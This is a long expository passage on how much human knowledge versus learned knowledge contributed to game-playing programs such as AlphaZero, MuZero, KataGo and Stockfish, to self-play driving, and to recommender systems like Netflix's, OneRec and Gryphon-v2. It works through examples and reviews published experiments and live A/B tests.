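P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. U is large for a move with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits increase. The search therefore starts from the network's probabilities and relies increasingly on its own results.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. In this example, k is 1 and every Q starts at zero. U is also zero for every move before the first simulation, so we assume the search breaks the tie by taking A, the most probable move.

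| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | B | +0.3 |

The first simulation of A gives a promising result. The second goes one move deeper into A and finds a strong reply for the opponent, which lowers A's average to −0.2. The search then switches to B and, if each visit there returns +0.3, keeps following it. After ten simulations, A has two visits, B has eight and C has none, so π is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C.

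By simulation 10, A has nearly caught up with B again, because its U grew while the search visited other moves. A longer search would return to A. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search would sometimes visit a move like C, which provided some of the variety that dice add in backgammon.

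### Training the network on the search

Once a game is over, the program knows z for each position in it: +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when p matches π. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

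Return to the example, and suppose that the network had estimated v = 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is

−(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.8 × log 0.3) = 1.07

so the loss is about 1.88 without the penalty. In a real network, gradient descent changes the parameters, and the outputs change as a result. To keep the arithmetic short, apply a step of 0.1 directly to v and to the three raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to v is −2 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.8, so v rises from 0.1 to 0.28. For each raw score the slope is p − π, which is 0.4 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. After the step, A's probability has fallen from 60% to about 58%, B's has risen from 30% to about 32%, and C's has barely moved. The loss is now about 1.54.

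A network can improve by copying a search that depends on the same network, because the search has information that the network's first guess lacks. The search applies the rules exactly, so it reaches the position after move A and the opponent's reply, where the danger may be much easier to recognise. It also averages many evaluations, which cancels some of their errors. Near the end of a game it reaches finished positions, which the rules score without error. At the start of training, when the network's outputs are close to noise, these finished positions provide nearly the only real information. The network learns to judge positions near the end, which lets later searches judge slightly earlier ones, and so on back toward the opening.

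Samuel had used the same idea when he corrected a quick score of a position with a score from a deeper search. Like Samuel's program, AlphaGo Zero learned from the value of positions, but it also learned from the moves its search chose.

Silver and colleagues measured how much the search contributed. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and 5,185 with search. The search doesn't improve on the network's first choice in every position, since the network's errors can mislead it, but a gap of more than 2,000 points shows that it usually does. The network had also learned much of what earlier searches had found. Without search, its rating was within 90 points of that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors.

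An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. It also overtook a network of the same design that was trained on human games.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues reported in the December 2017 preprint that they used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about 4 hours of training, in games at one second per move. The full training run took 9 hours and covered 44 million games. The 4-hour figure became famous, but one of the 5,000 TPUs working alone would have needed more than two years to generate the games played in that time.

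The two programs then played 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched only 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how it decides when to spend extra time on a move, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version used was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had tested properly, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already searched. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware and wanted to see Stockfish on a supercomputer too. Jose Camacho Collados, an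 AI researcher and international chess master, also objected in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) that DeepMind had published ten games, all AlphaZero wins, and had not released the code.

DeepMind answered most of this a year later with a much larger match of 1,000 games, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 championship. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it also had tables of solved endgames and 32 gigabytes for stored positions, up from one in the earlier match. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

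| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead implied by the Elo formula | About 100 | About 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. Some of that may be due to the longer games, since strong programs draw more often when they have more time. But AlphaZero still won. It also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. Matthew Lai, who had written Giraffe and by then worked at DeepMind, explained the choice of book in a forum post quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). The team expected critics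 to find a bad line in whatever book it chose, so it picked one that Stockfish had generated.

The hardware objection cannot be fully resolved, because AlphaZero played on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use, and would have been very slow on Stockfish's processors. DeepMind published pseudocode but not the program, so Leela's success is better evidence than the match that other people can make the method work.

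The match also does not show which part of AlphaZero was responsible for its result, because both its evaluation and its search differed from Stockfish's. Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits a learned evaluation because it averages out the evaluation's occasional large errors, while alpha-beta search can pass the largest error directly to the final decision. That argument was reasonable in 2017, when no program that combined a neural network with alpha-beta search could compete with the best hand-written programs, but Stockfish's later networks show that the combination can work very well.

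### MuZero and the parts that people still supply

When AlphaZero considers moving a knight, the rules of chess tell its search exactly what the board will look like afterwards. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a replacement for this step. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the network into three functions:

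- The representation function turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero.

The search then works entirely with hidden states. In training, the program runs the model for five steps along the moves it actually played, and compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with the real rewards and the search's results. A hidden state only has to lead to good predictions, so it doesn't have to correspond to a chessboard in any way a person could read.

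MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, for which DeepMind had no rules to put into the search, and beat the previous best learning program in 42 of them. Looking ahead helped less in the Atari games than in Go. The benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

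Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as needing no knowledge of the rules, which is true only of its planning. MuZero could not have learned without ordinary software that contained the rules, ran the games and reported the rewards.

| Program | What it learned | What people supplied, besides the rules and the aim of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Which terms to use, and their weights | The terms, the value of extra pieces, the search |
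| TD-Gammon | The evaluation | Network design, board encoding, expert features from version 1.0, the search |
| AlphaGo Zero | The evaluation and which moves to search first | Network design, board encoding, the search, the symmetries of the Go board |
| AlphaZero | The evaluation and which moves to search first | Network design, board encoding, the search |
| MuZero | The evaluation, which moves to search first, and the effects of moves | Network design, encoding of the board or screen, the search |

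The last column gets shorter but is never empty. Even the board encoding contains some human knowledge. AlphaZero's input for chess consisted of 119 grids, which showed where each type of piece had stood over the last eight positions. They also showed whether castling was still legal, how often the position had occurred and how many moves had passed without progress. Its designers chose these facts for the program to track, without including any advice on how to play well. People also designed the search formula, which DeepMind used in all three of the later programs.

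### What self-play needs

AlphaZero's 44 million training games would take about 5,000 years at one game per hour, so self-play needs a fast simulator that uses little computing power. The simulator must also be accurate, because a program can learn to exploit its mistakes. Board games are ideal in both respects. Tesauro contrasted them with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

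The result must also be easy to score, as it is in chess. The score has to reward the right thing, as Samuel's remark about give-away checkers shows, because self-play will make a program better at whatever the score rewards.

The program also needs an opponent of about the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, and so learns almost nothing about which moves were better. A copy of the program is always an even match, but it has the same blind spots, which is one reason for adding noise.

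In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that cannot lose to a perfect opponent cannot lose to a weak or unusual one either. It therefore matters little that a program trained by self-play has never played a human. This guarantee does not hold in tasks that involve cooperation.

### Self-play on the road

Driving is a good test of these conditions because it only partly meets them. Recent simulators reduce the computation needed to practise driving by representing traffic as vehicles and lanes instead of camera images. In one of them, Gigaflow, copies of a single driving policy shared the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. That paper describes a project to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu,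 Estonia.

Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). The paper's simulated drivers did not have to interpret camera images, and the other cars on the road drove exactly as they did, so we can't conclude that they are safer than human drivers.

Driving is also largely cooperative. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that self-play has mostly succeeded in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas drivers usually all do better if they avoid each other. If two copies of a program learn that the car heading north always goes first when they meet on a narrow street, they will never collide with each other there, but a human driver won't know the convention.

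To deal with this problem, *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving the way a model of human behaviour would. This makes the policy easier to share a road with but brings human examples back into training. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that a related method, which penalises departures from recorded human driving, keeps self-play from exploring beyond what people already do. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) offers a compromise, using self-play on maps of a new city to adapt a policy without any recordings of people driving there.

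Driving may not need self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car in simulated traffic with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play versions received twice as many training updates, but on average they drove about as well as the single-car version, with no consistent advantage. Ordinary cars that follow simple rules may be challenging enough for a program learning to drive in traffic, though a program learning to win at chess needs an opponent that keeps improving.

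## Controlled comparisons of built-in and learned knowledge in games

People have supplied less and less to game programs over time, but that trend doesn't show how much each contribution helped. Experiments that change one part of a program at a time can measure this, but few fully isolate that part, because changing it often changes something else too.

### Human games and self-play

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves that people had played on KGS, an online Go server. They then used each network to guide a search and compared the two players over three days of training.

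| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what a professional would do, and it lost anyway. Professionals don't always play the best move, and a network that learns to imitate them learns their mistakes as well. Even after 40 days of self-play, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero predicted only 51.3% of professional moves, although by then it was stronger than any human. (Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners too, but the errors in their own table, shown here, point the other way.)

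The two networks learned from different kinds of information as well as from different players' games. The KGS games came from amateurs, and the network trained on them learned only from the move played in each position. The self-play network learned from the search's probabilities for every move, which contain much more information, and its games improved as it did. So the experiment compares two whole training methods. It also compares them by hours of training, which favors self-play because hours don't reflect the computation AlphaGo Zero needed to generate its games, whereas the human games already existed.

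AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison in some ways. It used the same kind of network, search and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. It also kept the hand-made input features of the version that beat Lee Sedol, along with its rollouts, which are fast simulated games played out to the end. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. In DeepMind's internal tournament it was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, a gap of 327 points. The Elo formula turns that into

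expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.87

or 87 wins in 100 games. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. Chance typically moves such a result by three or four games, so the ratings and the match agree well, even though the ratings came from games at five seconds per move and the match gave each side two hours. (The published formula has e in place of 10, which would predict only 69 wins. This is probably a misprint, because the same paper equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, and that fits base 10.)

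The match does not establish that human knowledge made Master weaker. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, but Silver and colleagues did not report how long Master trained. Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero in three ways at once, so its features may have helped while its rollouts hurt, or the reverse. The match does show that a program can reach the highest level without any of the three.

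### Network design

Another DeepMind experiment used the same games but changed the network. The older AlphaGo used two separate networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. Each had 12 convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. AlphaGo Zero used one network with two outputs. It was also a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train.

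Silver and colleagues built four Go networks, covering every combination of a plain convolutional or residual design with separate or merged policy and value networks. They trained all four on the same 2 million self-play games, then gave each the same search and five seconds per move. Switching to residual networks added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 600-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 97%.

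The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at evaluating positions. Part of its advantage was speed, because the program ran only one network per position. Silver and colleagues thought the more important reason was that features useful for both tasks are less likely to reflect chance patterns in the data. The comparison of residual and non-residual networks does not isolate the effect of residual connections, because the residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in the main part instead of 12.

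On these figures, each choice added more playing strength than the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master. Neither required any knowledge of Go, and residual networks came from image recognition. But people made both choices, so leaving Go experts out of the program made it depend more on experts in neural networks.

Sometimes the network's design also contains knowledge of the game. Many recent chess networks are transformers, a type of network in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. A transformer needs some way to represent where each part is, and the usual methods come from text, where nearby words tend to matter most. But on a chessboard, a bishop can go from a1 to h8, the opposite corner, in a single move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual methods with one that adjusts the links between squares according to the position on the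 board. In small test models, the new method added 83 Elo points over a fixed encoding of the squares, and a model using it needed about 60% of the parameters and computation to match one using the old method.

In the full Leela program, with search, a large Chessformer network beat a convolutional network of about the same size by more than 100 points at each of three time limits. That test replaced the entire network, so the new encoding accounts for only part of the gain. The designers made connections along a long diagonal easier for the network to learn, but did not specify how valuable such a diagonal is.

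### Hand-made features in a learning program

The Go program KataGo provides a more direct test of hand-made features. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns through self-play, but its network also receives a few facts useful to a Go player. One is the number of liberties, or adjacent empty points, that a group of stones has. A group with no liberties is captured. Another is whether the opponent can capture stones in a ladder, a series of forced moves that can run across the board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

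*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares KataGo training runs of about two days, repeated with different parts removed, at equal self-play computation.

| Part removed | Elo rating | Extra training the part saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | |
| Go features and two small rules about passing | 1,168 | 55% |
| Predictions of the final score and of who will own each point | 1,139 | 65% |
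| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 60% |

The version with the features would be expected to score 72% against the version without them. Wu concluded that AlphaZero's success without such features was "far from obsoleting them".

Predicting the score and who will own each point helped even more. These are intermediate goals chosen by a person, which end-to-end training is supposed to make unnecessary. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged a fight in one corner, the result shows only the loss, and the network needs many games to learn which part of the board was responsible. If it also has to predict who will own each point, its largest errors are in that corner, and training corrects them directly. Wu suggested more generally that when the final result is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events too probably helps.

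These runs were short, so they measure how fast KataGo learned more than how good it could become. With enough training, a network might learn to recognise ladders by itself, and the features would then add little. But computation is always limited, so faster learning is still useful. With all of Wu's improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

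There is similar evidence from chess. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) gave a network extra inputs that it could have worked out from the board, such as the difference in material and which pieces are giving check. Its rating rose by about 97 Elo points (±30), although the researchers also removed two old inputs, the player's colour and the move number. The network predicted moves no better than before, but it evaluated positions more accurately. The total gain was up to 180 points when they also added an output that predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss and how long the game will last. The networks learned from about a million human games, so the gain might be different with self-play.

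### Deleting Stockfish's old evaluation

In 2023 the Stockfish developers ran the opposite experiment and took hand-written knowledge out of a program that already had a strong network. Before they deleted the old evaluation, about a quarter of the code, they played three tests of 100,000 games each between versions with and without it. In the first, the version without it won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew 49,492. Counting draws as half, its score was

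(24,916 + 49,492/2)/100,000 = 0.49662

and the Elo formula, turned around, gives the difference in strength:

400 × log₁₀(0.49662/0.50338) = −2.35

The other two tests gave losses of 1.74 and 1.70 points, with margins of error of about one point, so the old evaluation still helped. But Stockfish's developers decided it wasn't worth maintaining.

The two-point loss is tiny next to the gain of about 90 points from Stockfish's switch to a network in 2020, but the 2020 test compared two complete ways of evaluating positions. By 2023 Stockfish used the old evaluation only to score nearly decided positions, and the network could do that almost as well. KataGo's features helped much more because they were given to a network early in its training.

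### Chess without search

A chess program can also be trained on the results of search and then play without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for up to 50 milliseconds per estimate. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the roughly 15 billion resulting estimates, to predict each one from the position and the move alone. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

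Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without their searches.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela's network | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer, and the Stockfish that it learned from | 2,299 | 2,711 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move with search, and without it they evaluated the position after each legal move once. In all three rows, search adds between 400 and 500 points, so a program with search would score more than 90% against its counterpart without search. The first two rows are the better test of what search adds, because both sides use the same network.

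The transformer is best known for its rating of 2,895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2,299. They suggested three possible reasons for the gap: people often resign lost positions where a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games and online ratings run well above those from games over a physical board.

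The transformer also relied on some hand-written rules and, in some winning positions, on search. In a completely won position, many moves have almost the same predicted chance of winning, so the program could switch between plans without ever finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers therefore checked them with Stockfish, which uses search, and played Stockfish's choice. They also wrote a rule for avoiding draws by repetition, since the network's input didn't include earlier positions.

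More recent networks play better and need less computation. Monroe and colleagues' large Chessformer, which also plays without search, reached 2,374 on the same scale with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. It reached 2,466 when it evaluated every legal move, as the transformer does.

### Search before training, and look-ahead inside the network

All of these programs needed search to learn to play well, but it was used to prepare their training data rather than to choose moves when they played. Stockfish would have needed about 24 years on a single processor to produce the estimates used to train the transformer. Chessformer learned from Leela's self-play games, in which the search examined about 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues found that the design of the network behind those games made almost no difference to the result, and concluded that the strength of the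 searching player mattered far more.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer with self-play that used no search. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of 8, and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. They picked it from many versions, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. The original network had already learned from search, so the result is little evidence of how strong a program could become by starting from random play and never using search.

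A separate question is whether these networks carry out something like a search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in one of Leela's networks. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple program that read the network's intermediate values could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network might contain this information without using it, so the researchers also altered the values on squares involved in future moves, which had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along several alternative lines, but the amount of look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

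So Leela's network has absorbed some of what search does, but it doesn't do it reliably. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often Chessformer found a forced checkmate without search:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network occasionally misses even a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where it gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A search that applies the rules would try the queen move, detect checkmate and stop.

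Some of these failures happen after the network has found the answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move another Leela network would have picked if its calculation had stopped at each layer. The study collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final layer did not. Signs of look-ahead remained, but later layers shifted toward safer play, and the rejected solutions were mostly sacrifices. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A preference for safety is sensible in most positions, and a program with search can check whether a given position is an exception.

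A network may also depend on the kind of positions it learned from. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the transformer's play drops toward amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Alpha-beta search works the same way from any starting position, although the evaluation it relies on may get worse.

Getting better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make a chess program play better. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of Chessformer only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Puzzle accuracy, like the Go network's accuracy at predicting professional moves, was easier to measure than playing strength but a poor guide to who would win.

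### Exact rules and cheap feedback

These experiments are unusually easy in games because developers can repeat a test many times under the same conditions, which a company can't do with a new recommender. The Stockfish developers could detect a loss of two Elo points because they could play 100,000 games, each with a clear result under the rules. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so with 100 games it would have been about 35 points instead of one, too large to detect the loss.

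Exact rules also let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games. Ruoss and colleagues' program could play without search because it was trained on positions labelled by Stockfish. They note that their method needs such a strong source and is unlikely to do much better than it. In a field without exact rules or a strong source of labels, a program may have to rely on human knowledge for longer. KataGo's features reduced its training by about a third, which is useful when more games require only computer time, and could matter much more when every example requires a patient or a customer. But it would also be harder in those fields to find out that a feature was wrong.

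## Recommender systems: the record and the tests on live users

Unlike chess programs, recommender systems have neither exact rules nor a stronger program to label their data. But they began learning people's preferences in the 1990s, long before the strongest chess programs used learned evaluation. Engineers continued to design everything else by hand for much longer, including the features, the stages and the objective. Companies have recently begun to merge the stages, and their published tests on live users show how far this has gone.

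### Preferences came first

In 1992 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described Tapestry, a system for filtering email and news, and coined the term "collaborative filtering" for its method. Users wrote their own filters. A filter might select every message about a project that a certain colleague had answered, or every article that somebody had marked as worth reading. Tapestry stored people's reactions and ran the queries, but did not learn from them. Users had to know whose judgement to trust, which is feasible in one office but not among millions of strangers.

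Within a few years, programs were working that out from data. GroupLens, a 1994 system for the Usenet discussion network, predicted that a reader would like articles that readers with similar ratings had liked. If Ana and Ben had agreed about twenty articles, Ben's rating of the next one counted heavily in the prediction for Ana. Nobody had to describe the articles or Ana's tastes. People still chose the formula for measuring agreement, and *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* classes these early methods as heuristics.

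Matrix factorisation, which became prominent in the 2000s, gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers and learns all of them from ratings. With two numbers each, a simple version is

predicted rating = average + viewer's 1st × film's 1st + viewer's 2nd × film's 2nd

Suppose the average is 3.5 stars, Ana's numbers are 1 and −0.5, and a film's are 0.8 and 0.4. The prediction is 3.5 + (1 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 4.1. Ana gives the film 5 stars, so the error is 0.9. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, changes Ana's numbers to 1.072 and −0.464 and the film's to 0.89 and 0.355. The prediction rises to 4.29.

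The same step changes the predictions for films that Ana has never rated. For a film with the numbers 0.5 and 0.5, her predicted rating rises from 3.75 to 3.80. After many millions of steps, the first number might separate action films from romances, but nobody chose it for that, and often it matches no category a person would name. These numbers are learned features, and Netflix was using them years before Giraffe learned its own for chess.

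Netflix made the method famous with a contest it opened in 2006. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict ratings with 10% less error than its own program, Cinematch. Netflix measured error as the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the final test. In 2009 the winning team reached 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement, by blending hundreds of models.

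Netflix never used the winning blend. It had already adopted two models from an earlier stage of the contest, one of them matrix factorisation, and its engineers decided that the blend's extra accuracy didn't justify the work of putting it into service. The company was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people played. Netflix had chosen star ratings as the contest's target, and the contestants' success in predicting them could not show whether that was the right target.

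### Features and stages took longer

A linear formula adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so it can't represent a preference that depends on two facts together. Suppose people who have a certain film app often install a certain music app, while other people rarely do. An engineer can handle this by writing a combined feature that equals 1 only when the user has the film app and the app being ranked is the music app. But someone has to think of each type of combination, and the formula learns nothing about pairs that never occurred in the data.

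*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes how Google's app store kept such features and added a neural network. The "wide" half of the system is a linear model with hand-made combinations of features, which is good at memorising particular pairings. The "deep" half learns a list of numbers for each app and user property, much as matrix factorisation does, and can generalise to pairings it hasn't seen. In a live test, the two halves together led to significantly more app installations than either half alone, so the hand-made combinations still helped a system that could learn its own, as the Go features did in KataGo.

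YouTube's neural recommender of the same year had two stages. One network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second network scored those candidates using much more information about each. Engineers still worked hard on the inputs, such as how long ago the viewer last watched a channel and how often she had passed over a video. They also removed the order of her searches from the input, because a model given her latest search tended to fill her home page with its results.

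Recommender systems work in stages because running the best model on every item in the catalogue each time somebody opens the app would take too much compute. A service runs models that need little compute on many items and more demanding ones on a few. At Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, more than 15 candidate generators together find about 10,000 tracks per request. A pre-ranker cuts these to 3,000, and a ranker puts the final list in order.

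Each stage limits the next, because a ranker cannot promote a track that the pre-ranker has thrown away. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) counts hundreds of competing goals at Kuaishou, from viewers, creators and the company, which enter at different stages. A fix in one stage often causes a new problem in another, which engineers then patch too, so patches accumulate. Deep Blue's builders had a similar job with their evaluation function, but they had only one objective.

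### Generating a recommendation

A generative recommender generates the next item instead of scoring items from a list. Kuaishou introduced one, OneRec, in February 2025. Every video needs an identifier that the network can generate, so OneRec gives each one a semantic ID, a sequence of three codes.

Another network first summarises the video as a long list of numbers, based on its caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames. The network is trained to give similar summaries to videos that appeal to the same viewers. To see how a summary becomes a code, suppose it has only two numbers, (2.3, 0.9).

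1. The nearest first-level centre is number 7, at (2, 1). The first code is 7, and subtracting the centre leaves (0.3, −0.1).
2. The nearest second-level centre to that remainder is number 3, at (0.25, 0). The second code is 3, and (0.05, −0.1) is left.
3. The nearest third-level centre is number 12, so the full ID is 7-3-12.

Videos with the same first code are broadly similar, and each further code narrows the category. With 8,192 centres per level, there are about 550 billion possible IDs, far more than there are videos.

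A transformer then takes the viewer's history as input and predicts the codes one at a time, as a language model predicts words. If it gives code 7 a probability of 0.2, code 3 a probability of 0.5 after that, and code 12 a probability of 0.4 after both, the video's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. When this video is the next one in the training record, the loss is −log 0.04, or about 3.2, and gradient descent makes all three codes more likely. To recommend videos, the system searches over code sequences, keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step, and ends with up to 512 candidates.

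Training on the record alone only teaches OneRec to imitate the old system's selections, because the record covers only what that system showed. So Kuaishou's engineers added a reward model, a separate network that predicts a viewer's reactions to a video and merges them into one score. In reinforcement learning, OneRec generates a group of candidates, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

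advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the last candidate more likely and the first less likely. The reward model can also pick the best of the generated candidates when a viewer is waiting for a video.

### The live tests

Kuaishou tested OneRec with and without that second job, on its main app and on a lighter version called Kuaishou Lite. The test ran for a week on 5% of traffic, in feeds with 400 million daily users.

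| Change from the existing system | OneRec alone: main app | OneRec alone: Lite | With reward-model selection: main app | With reward-model selection: Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.06% | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.40% | +2.52% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | −2.64% | +2.43% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | −2.75% | +3.24% | +2.28% |

Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant, so OneRec alone did not differ significantly from the existing system on that measure, and it did worse on likes and follows. With selection, it beat the existing system on every measure in the table. For someone who spends two hours a day in the app, a 0.54% gain is about 39 seconds. A gain this small still matters because companies run these systems for hundreds of millions of people and have already tuned them for years.

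But the existing system was at a disadvantage, because OneRec replaced only the traffic that received cached results. Kuaishou reuses results from an earlier request to save computation when demand is high. The engineers therefore set up another group, with 1% of traffic, in which the old system computed new results for every request. Compared with that group, OneRec with selection gained only 0.20% on the main app and 0.55% on Lite, where likes fell by 1.71%.

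More than half of the headline gain probably came from fresh results, which the old system could also have supplied at a higher cost. By the same subtraction, OneRec alone would have scored about 0.3% below an uncached old system on the main app and 0.6% below it on Lite. This comparison across groups is not a direct test, but it makes "one model matches the whole pipeline" a generous reading. OneRec's strongest result may be its low running cost, which let Kuaishou stop relying on the cache.

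*Gryphon-v2* describes a more complete replacement at Yandex Music. One model replaced the more than 15 candidate generators, the pre-ranker and the ranker for 8% of eligible users, while another 8% kept the old system. The number of users who listened for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41%. Listening time rose by 1.62% and likes by 7.12%, while the share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%. The two systems took about the same time to respond.

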